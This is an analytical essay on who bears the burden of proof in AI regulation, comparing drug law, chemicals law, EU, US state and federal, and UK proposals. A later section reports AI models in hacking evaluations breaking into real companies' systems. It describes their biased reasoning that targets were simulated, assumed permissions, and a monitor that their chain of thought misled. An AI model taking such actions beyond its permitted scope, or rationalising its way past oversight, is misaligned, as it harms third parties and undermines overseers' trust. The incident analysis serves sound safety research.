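The United States adopted prior approval for medicines in two steps. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it. A 1938 law made manufacturers submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 the FDA received an application for the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing it, repeatedly judged the evidence incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it had harmed thousands of children in countries that allowed its sale.

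Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. A manufacturer now has to show that its drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year, and a drug stays off the market if the agency misses that target.

US chemicals law long put the burden of proof on the regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 60,000 existing chemicals stay on the market, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only by showing that it posed an "unreasonable risk". The agency also had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would be adequate. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court accepted that asbestos dust causes cancer but overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder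 measures would be inadequate.

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 with the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must first register it and submit safety data. This differs from US law less than people sometimes claim, because registration is mainly a burden of production. A company with a complete file can start selling without anyone agreeing that the chemical is safe. Companies need permission only for a list of especially worrying substances. To get it, they must show that they control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. Authorities must show that any other chemical poses an unacceptable risk before restricting it.

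### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines disclosure with a power to prohibit. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is as capable as the most advanced models, and classifies it as having systemic risk.

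The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission remains in doubt, it rejects the arguments and the classification stands. This presumption therefore shifts the burden of persuasion, whereas presumptions under the US federal rule for civil cases shift only the burden of production. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations is not subject to the stricter rules by default, but the Commission can designate it, for example because of its measured abilities or its number of users.

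Developers can still sell a model with this classification, but they must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. As with other process rules, wrongly classifying a safe model does little harm and the testing produces evidence, so the presumption is easy to defend even though computing power is a crude guide to danger.

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Developers that have not signed must find another adequate way to show that they comply. Signatories set their own criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers of ability and a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that testers failed to bring out a model's full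 ability. A signatory may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add protections, restrict the release or hold the model back.

On paper, this is a rule-out rule like Anthropic's old one. The developer also decides whether it has met the standard and does not need the Commission's approval before release. But it must send the Commission a report that justifies the decision and describes conditions under which the justification would fail. The Commission can challenge the reasoning after release.

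The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

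The Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can demand risk reduction, but it does not repeat that test for a withdrawal, the harsher measure. In practice, the Commission would probably need at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a developer can challenge them in court. The Commission would not have to prove that the model will cause harm, however. On complex technical questions, EU judges mostly ask whether it made an obvious mistake.

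If the evidence stays inconclusive, the model remains on sale by default. But the Commission can also try to show that the developer failed in its duty to assess the risk properly, which may be much easier than showing that the model is dangerous. A developer that ran one weak test and found nothing could therefore be found in breach of that duty, even if nobody ever learns whether its model was safe.

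### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release it. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law concerns *catastrophic risk*, which the text on Counsel Stack defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

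To win a penalty under SB 53, California's attorney general would have to prove that a company broke its own framework, failed to publish something required or made a misleading statement. The standard of proof would presumably be the ordinary civil one, and the penalty could be up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so a company could publish a framework that allowed very risky releases, follow it and stay within the law.

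Defenders of SB 53 see disclosure as a way to get evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how the law leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Anthropic supported the law partly because, without it, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. These are good reasons to require disclosure. But Ziosi also thinks California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, and without that ability the state can verify very little.

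New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The attorney general would still have had to prove the risk, but the case would have been about the model's safety. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, a developer that makes the required disclosures can sell a model with a 35 per cent chance of being too dangerous.

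### The FRONTIER Act

No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The main bill that would let the government stop a release is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and neither had acted by September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current term ends.

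The biggest developers would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private evaluator with a government licence. It would judge whether the company's protections are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. This resembles the comparison of F and M in the threshold formula. The bill does not specify what an evaluator should conclude if it can't tell, but it gives evaluators a reason to be cautious. An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But evaluators also have a reason to be lenient, because developers choose and pay them.

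If an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two stages:

1. A *provisional order* needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. It lasts up to 45 days, and the secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent.
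2. A *final order* needs a written finding with reasons. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at the time.

The developer can demand a hearing on the provisional order, at which the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate". The secretary, or an officer the secretary picks, runs the hearing. The developer cannot go to court before the final order, except on constitutional claims. A judge can then set the order aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. A judge who thought the risk unproven would still have to uphold an order that the secretary had reasonably explained.

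The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" also makes the claim easier to prove. The risk must be "present or impending", but the catastrophe itself may be unlikely. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 3 per cent chance of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The government can then prove beyond doubt that the risk exists. The dispute will be about whether 3 per cent is "material", which the bill does not quantify. Congress could prevent a good deal of litigation by setting a threshold.

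### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill's trigger, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), is a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 specifies. The FRONTIER Act has a similar trigger but a very different procedure.

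Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to take down a model and make a detailed case of its own, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the department could never set standards for them. The model would stay up until the government persuaded a judge, and the government would lose if the evidence were inconclusive. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, allows a model to be taken down before the arguments are heard.

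The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model up. In the formula's terms, the draft includes F but omits M. Anthropic could answer that the trigger already accounts for M, since a court would weigh the harms of blocking only in a case about catastrophe. But the trigger sets only a minimum, so a judge following the text might give the same weight to a model that could kill 60 people as to one that could kill millions.

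*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz rejects the reply's comparison with urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants, arguing that those dangers are limited, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. Even workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without hearing the other side.

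Mowshowitz is right that when the danger is urgent, the model should be suspended before the dispute is settled. The loss from a mistaken suspension of a few weeks is a fraction of F, while the loss from a mistaken delay could be all of M. Anthropic's worry about abuse is also reasonable, since a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes. The provisional order in the FRONTIER Act reduces much of that risk by expiring after 45 days. Its weaker point is that no independent judge sees the evidence during that time. A court hearing within, say, two weeks of suspension would protect companies better without leaving a dangerous model in use while lawyers prepare.

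The draft is also weaker than Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. That framework would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail tests, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. The draft would override parts of the state laws and, Hashim reports, stop state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic will revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino committed to new wording on state law but offered only further discussion on the burden of proof.

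### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, reviews it provision by provision. OpenAI proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it has enough expertise and staff. The evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

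The evaluation therefore works as disclosure. Even if CAISI found a model extremely dangerous, the developer could lawfully release it under this part of the blueprint and publish an explanation. The table compares the blueprint with the laws and bills.

| Law or proposal | Claim at issue | Who must prove it, and how strongly | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models above 10²⁵ operations | The model poses no systemic risk | Developer, with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | Stricter duties apply |
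| EU AI Act, withdrawal of a model | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Commission, with no set level of confidence | Model stays on sale |
| SB 53 and RAISE | The developer broke its disclosure duties | State attorney general, probably "more likely than not" | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | Any suspension ends |
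| Anthropic's draft | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, to a court that owes it no deference | Model stays on sale |
| OpenAI's blueprint | None that could stop a release | Nobody | Developer decides |

### Deadlines, staff and exemptions

OpenAI's blueprint also sets a deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI misses it, for example because it lacks staff or computers, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest", and proposes a limited extension instead of automatic permission. CAISI could not have blocked the release anyway, but a missed deadline means the public loses any warning the evaluation would have given.

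Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes two evaluations in time, and the other three models are released without one. A four-week extension would let it finish two more. With the extension and a third team, it could evaluate all five. Under OpenAI's rule, the hiring budget would determine how many models the government examined, though the people voting on that budget might not see it as a decision about safety. Khan points out that CAISI would be competing with AI companies for scarce experts, with roughly $100 million a year in funding under an earlier draft of the Obernolte and Trahan bill.

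Making developers wait for approval also causes problems when the regulator is late. Until 2016, a US company could start making a new chemical if the EPA had not acted within 90 days of receiving notice. Congress then reversed the default, so the company now has to wait for a decision, but gets its fee back if the agency is late. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. Some of the delayed chemicals were probably safer than those already on sale.

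The default also affects how developers and regulators behave. If a developer may release once the deadline passes without a decision, it gains by answering the regulator's questions slowly, unless the clock stops while the regulator waits, as it did in effect for Kelsey. If the developer must wait for approval, the regulator has little reason to hurry. Khan's extension is a sensible compromise if it can be used only once and the agency must explain the delay publicly. The EU's Code of Practice takes another approach when evaluators are scarce. A developer that searched early for a qualified outside evaluator and found none may proceed without one, but must count the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

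A deadline could also defeat a restriction under the FRONTIER Act. A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to rule. If the developer uses all ten days, the ruling is due on day 40 and the order lapses on day 45. The secretary can issue a final order only after ruling and before the provisional order lapses, and can issue another provisional order only if the facts are materially different. If the department rules a week late, the model can return to use even though no one has found it safe. Congress could prevent this by keeping the provisional order in force until the ruling, with an outer limit so that the department could not stall.

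The FRONTIER Act exempts a developer from needing a licensed evaluator unless it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $20 billion of investors' money but had little revenue would be exempt, however capable its model. The secretary could still suspend that model, but might have no evidence from inside the company to act on.

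The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and regulators could raise that figure but not lower it. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the bill would not cover the new model. The EU's rule is more flexible because the Commission can change its threshold in either direction and designate individual models below it.

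Timing can also create a temporary exemption. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither will protect the public in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act seems to have this problem, since it would apparently immediately stop states from enforcing laws like SB 53 but give large developers up to a year to publish the safety frameworks that federal law would require. Congress could easily fix this by letting the state duties continue until the federal ones begin.

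### The UK committee's proposals

The UK has no law specifically on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute tests models before release only when developers agree. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's protections, including the absence of evidence of safety before release and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. For now, if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety, the company's view prevails by default. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in such cases.

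Closing the two gaps would create different burdens of proof. A duty to provide evidence of safety before release would put at least a burden of production on the developer. A power to stop deployment would normally require the government to justify using it. If Parliament adopted the duty without the power, a regulator might receive alarming evidence and be unable to act on it, while the power alone might leave the regulator without evidence to justify acting. The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and legal powers for the government to access models.

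The committee rightly lists the missing definitions of acceptable risk first, because a developer cannot show that a model is safe enough until someone has defined "safe enough". It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to do so. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had argued in September that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with those best able to prevent it, which for frontier models usually means the developers.

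Parliament has not acted on these recommendations, which would also be hard to enforce abroad. The committee notes that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of UK law. The UK could bar a foreign company from offering a hosted model to British customers, but it could not recall published weights, so the committee also asks for stronger safeguards before an irreversible release.

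### The case for and against prior approval

Some people want AI law to work like drug law. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of AI, recommended licences for the most advanced systems. Developers would have to prove that a system is suitable for release, and independent auditors could prohibit its release. Khan's criticism of OpenAI's blueprint supports this kind of prohibition for the worst dangers, because publishing a warning or paying damages afterwards doesn't undo a catastrophe.

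Prior approval also gives developers a reason to gather evidence, whereas under a prohibition law what they find may only help the government's case against them. Thalidomide shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Kelsey could refuse to approve the drug because the company had not shown it to be safe. She did not have to prove that it harmed unborn children, which nobody in the United States could have done in 1960.

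Drug regulation also provides the most serious evidence against prior approval. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better on average. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline the law caused, since the decline began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. But the law surely deprived some patients of useful medicines. A year-long review would be even more disruptive for AI, since a company might replace the model two or three times before the review ended.

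The objection that a duty to prove safety could amount to a ban applies here too. The FDA can rely on clinical trials, but Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even a model's ability to help with weapons. Regulators might turn to the companies for help designing the tests, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the audits in the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk. Keeping audit files confidential would be a better response to that risk than dropping the audits.

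Approval before sale can also come too late, because a model can escape control or break into other systems while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development and internal use, which a rule modelled on drug sales would not cover.

These arguments favour prior approval for only some releases. The case for approval is strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a very capable model, because no later order can bring them back and the developer can meanwhile offer the model through its own servers. For a hosted model, the power to suspend it quickly gives much of the same protection with less delay, provided that somebody is watching for danger and a court soon reviews the suspension. Regulators could begin with hacking risks, where tests already show clearly what a model can do. For biological weapons, they would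 first need a test that a harmless model could pass.

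## Deciding whether a model or its operators caused an incident

A government that can suspend a model also has to decide how to respond to an incident. If the people running the model made a mistake, better equipment and procedures may be enough. If the model behaved badly, its developer may have to retrain or withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A US Senate subcommittee called its September hearing on the subject "Rogue AI", which implies that the models were at fault. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done.

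Anthropic at first attributed its own incidents mainly to operational failure, but withdrew that view six weeks later. By then it had changed how far it trusted the models' written reasoning as a guide to what they believed, though it had learned little new about what the models did in those incidents.

### Three separate questions

An investigation has to answer three questions:

1. What happened? This covers which systems the model reached, what it did there and what harm followed.
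2. Which failures were necessary? A failure was necessary if the incident would not have happened without it.
3. Was the model's conduct at fault? It was if the model fell short of how we should want a model to behave, given the evidence it had. A fault in this sense is a defect to correct, whether or not a model can deserve blame.

Operator error and a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) can together cause an incident. People who ask which of the two was responsible merge the last two questions and assume that only one answer can be right. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 hacking exercises and mistakenly leaves 100 of them connected to the internet, and the model attacks a real system in 80 of those 100. Sealing every exercise would have prevented all 80 incidents, and so would a model that always stopped before attacking a real system. Both failures were necessary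 for every incident, so we can't attribute some of the 80 to the operators and the rest to the model.

An action may be necessary for an incident to happen and still be blameless. Suppose a bank asks someone to empty a safe in a security drill and tells them the notes are fake, but a clerk has left real ones inside. The bank would not have lost the money if the person had refused, yet they did nothing wrong. We would judge them differently if they had seen a cashier pay a customer with notes from the same safe and then emptied it anyway. A model can also be at fault without causing harm, for example if it tries to get out of a sealed test and fails.

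Courts have rules on legal causation, which help determine who pays. A developer may be about to release the same model to millions of people, so it needs to know whether the model or its operators caused the incident even if nobody sues.

### The July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

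- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked the company, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's systems, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

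Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A *harness* is the software that runs a test and connects the model to its tools.) The company argued that the instructions and the open connection had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It acknowledged that the distinction between the two kinds of failure was not perfectly sharp, and criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, whatever the model believed.

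The evidence for that belief was the chain of thought, in which Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. By default, Anthropic took this as a true report of what the model believed. But the same transcript contained reasons for doubt. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that it was in a simulation after all, partly on the grounds that the computers gave the year as 2026. If Anthropic had instead treated the reasoning as a possible excuse by default, the July evidence could not have shown that the belief was sincere, and Anthropic would have had to leave the question of fault open.

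A model's statement about its beliefs is informative only if the model would be unlikely to make it otherwise. Suppose that a model which really thinks it is in a simulation writes so 95 per cent of the time, and that one which has doubts but is looking for a reason to continue writes so 80 per cent of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after reading the statement, put the chance of a sincere belief at

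0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

An admission that a target is real is much better evidence, because a model looking for reasons to continue would seldom write one. Opus 4.7 wrote one in all four of its runs. Anthropic still grouped Opus 4.7 with the other models in July because the model had assumed the real company was part of the exercise.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors also applied the July default. When Anthropic later ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning in the transcript led the monitor to treat the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

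### Why Anthropic changed its view

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. It listed open questions, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, found *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and *recklessness*, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could do harm. The company conceded that in July it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

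Some of the new evidence came from reading the Mythos 5 transcript more closely. Researchers showed each tool output in the transcript, without the rest of the text, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in only three of its actions, or about 1 per cent. In 72 per cent it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real.

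This comparison is slightly unfair to the model in the incident. The copies had not read an instruction saying that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts such an instruction should discount some signs that the internet is real. But enough evidence should outweigh the instruction. If a model starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each new piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent pieces are enough to make the real internet the more likely explanation. The run lasted almost 1,900 actions. Many of the signs were not independent, but it is hard to see how a model reasoning without bias could have kept concluding that everything was simulated.

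The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, even though the evidence that the systems were real had kept growing. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. When it conceded a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or cut back what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

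The most informative experiments edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. In reruns starting just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to a live system on the public internet changed what it did. After that, it never published the software by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

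These results compare what the model did under different conditions, so they don't depend on its account of itself. Mythos 5 behaved as if its default was to treat every target as simulated unless something proved beyond doubt that it was real. That standard of proof was so high that even strong evidence that a target was real made almost no difference to the model's actions.

Reminders had only a brief effect. When the researchers inserted a message restating which systems were within the exercise, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if three of its own turns came in between. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the instructions had set clear limits. That may still be true, since a model that never starts an attack has no momentum to overcome,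 but these results suggest that limits stated once at the start of a very long task could lose their effect.

Evidence from inside the model was weaker. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of these (19 per cent) the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so it remains unclear whether Mythos 5 was sincere.

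All of these methods have limits. An edited transcript may look artificial to the model, and one that already contains harmful actions may encourage more of them. Other AI models graded most of the answers. Anthropic's researchers write that they trust the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most because they have the most experience interpreting them. Both, however, depend on the model reporting honestly on itself. Anthropic therefore still relies on the chain of thought but now checks it against the model's actions.

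### Fault without a finding about belief

We can judge the model's conduct without knowing whether it was sincere. In one of the follow-up tests, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researcher asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, then by the threshold formula the model should stop when the chance that the target is real exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. Its first estimate was well above that, and its second was around or above it. Failing an exercise does so little harm that the true threshold is probably lower still, so a model that sincerely held either estimate was reckless to continue.

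The model has a fair defence. Anthropic told it that it had no internet access, gave it the task of attacking computers and set no limits on where it could look. Realistic details are also common in such exercises. In August, Anthropic accepted that the set-up had contributed to the models' behaviour, and it now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. These failures explain why the model began with a strong presumption that everything was simulated, but not why it kept acting on that presumption when the evidence changed.

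Another incident, during a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports this view. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a mistaken connection could not explain what followed. AISI (2026) reports that the model tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone outside the test, though it did no real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour severe. The institute investigated its own containment as well as the model's conduct, and it holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It was right to examine both, because a failure by either the model or its operators does not excuse the other.

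### Different faults in different models

In July, Anthropic expressed some cautious optimism about the research model, the newest of the three, because it had stopped once it recognised a real company. Anthropic also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, and reruns supported the warning. When researchers replayed the transcript from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have had a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

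The research model did much better when it was allowed to give up. Its intended target had gone offline during the run, and the exercise offered no acceptable way to stop. When researchers replayed that moment with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns. The operators were at fault for not providing this option, and they can easily add it to any test.

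Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real only reduced how often it acted against the company's site from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions were only reading. A firmer message from the operator cut it to zero. When asked, the model claimed to be authorised in 75 per cent of its answers. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, and whether this covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission, so its main fault was that it almost never considered the question on its own.

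An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in a fourth incident, which Anthropic had not known about in July. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it. A fault in the harness prevented this, and the model tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside party's system and read someone's personal information, and it never questioned whether it was allowed to. The incident probably required both operational failures, the open connection and the broken exit, but the model was also at fault. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment but is less concerned about this case than about the others.

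### Replications and their limits

To find out how often models would behave this way, Anthropic built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going beyond what was permitted. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
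| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

If the 150 runs Anthropic reports were for each model, chance could not plausibly explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest. The newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.7, which had also attacked a real company. The table is therefore good evidence that Mythos 5 was unusual, but not that Anthropic's models have been improving steadily. Anthropic cautions against using the test to make fine distinctions between models.

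The percentages also don't estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that can tell a simulation from reality may look worse in this test than it would be in real use. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that too readily assumes it is in a simulation will do the same things when the environment is real, as Mythos 5 did.

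Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but its own choices were part of the explanation. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible. The other was not, and it scored slightly worse on tests of good behaviour. Anthropic released the second version because the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found that version much more usable. It now considers this a mistake. It had treated a difference too small to stand out as no difference, as can happen in an underpowered trial. Because Anthropic helped create the model's fault, a finding against the model doesn't clear the company.

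### What the search left out

Anthropic's July account also depended on which runs the company had searched. Its review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agents it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and those runs counted as harmless by default. Assembling transcripts for METR's outside review led Anthropic to discover the gap in August, before the review began. The missing set contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January, although the July account dated the earliest incidents to April.

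Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four again is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 60 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident. The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic has missed a similar case, but it is weaker evidence about misconduct that leaves different traces.

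### When the company sets the terms

At OpenAI, outsiders investigated the models' conduct, but the company controlled what they could see and for how long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff, one of them Cotra, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research first had two days at OpenAI's offices and about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They write that the extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. Without those visits, readers would have had a noticeably poorer account and little way to know what it lacked.

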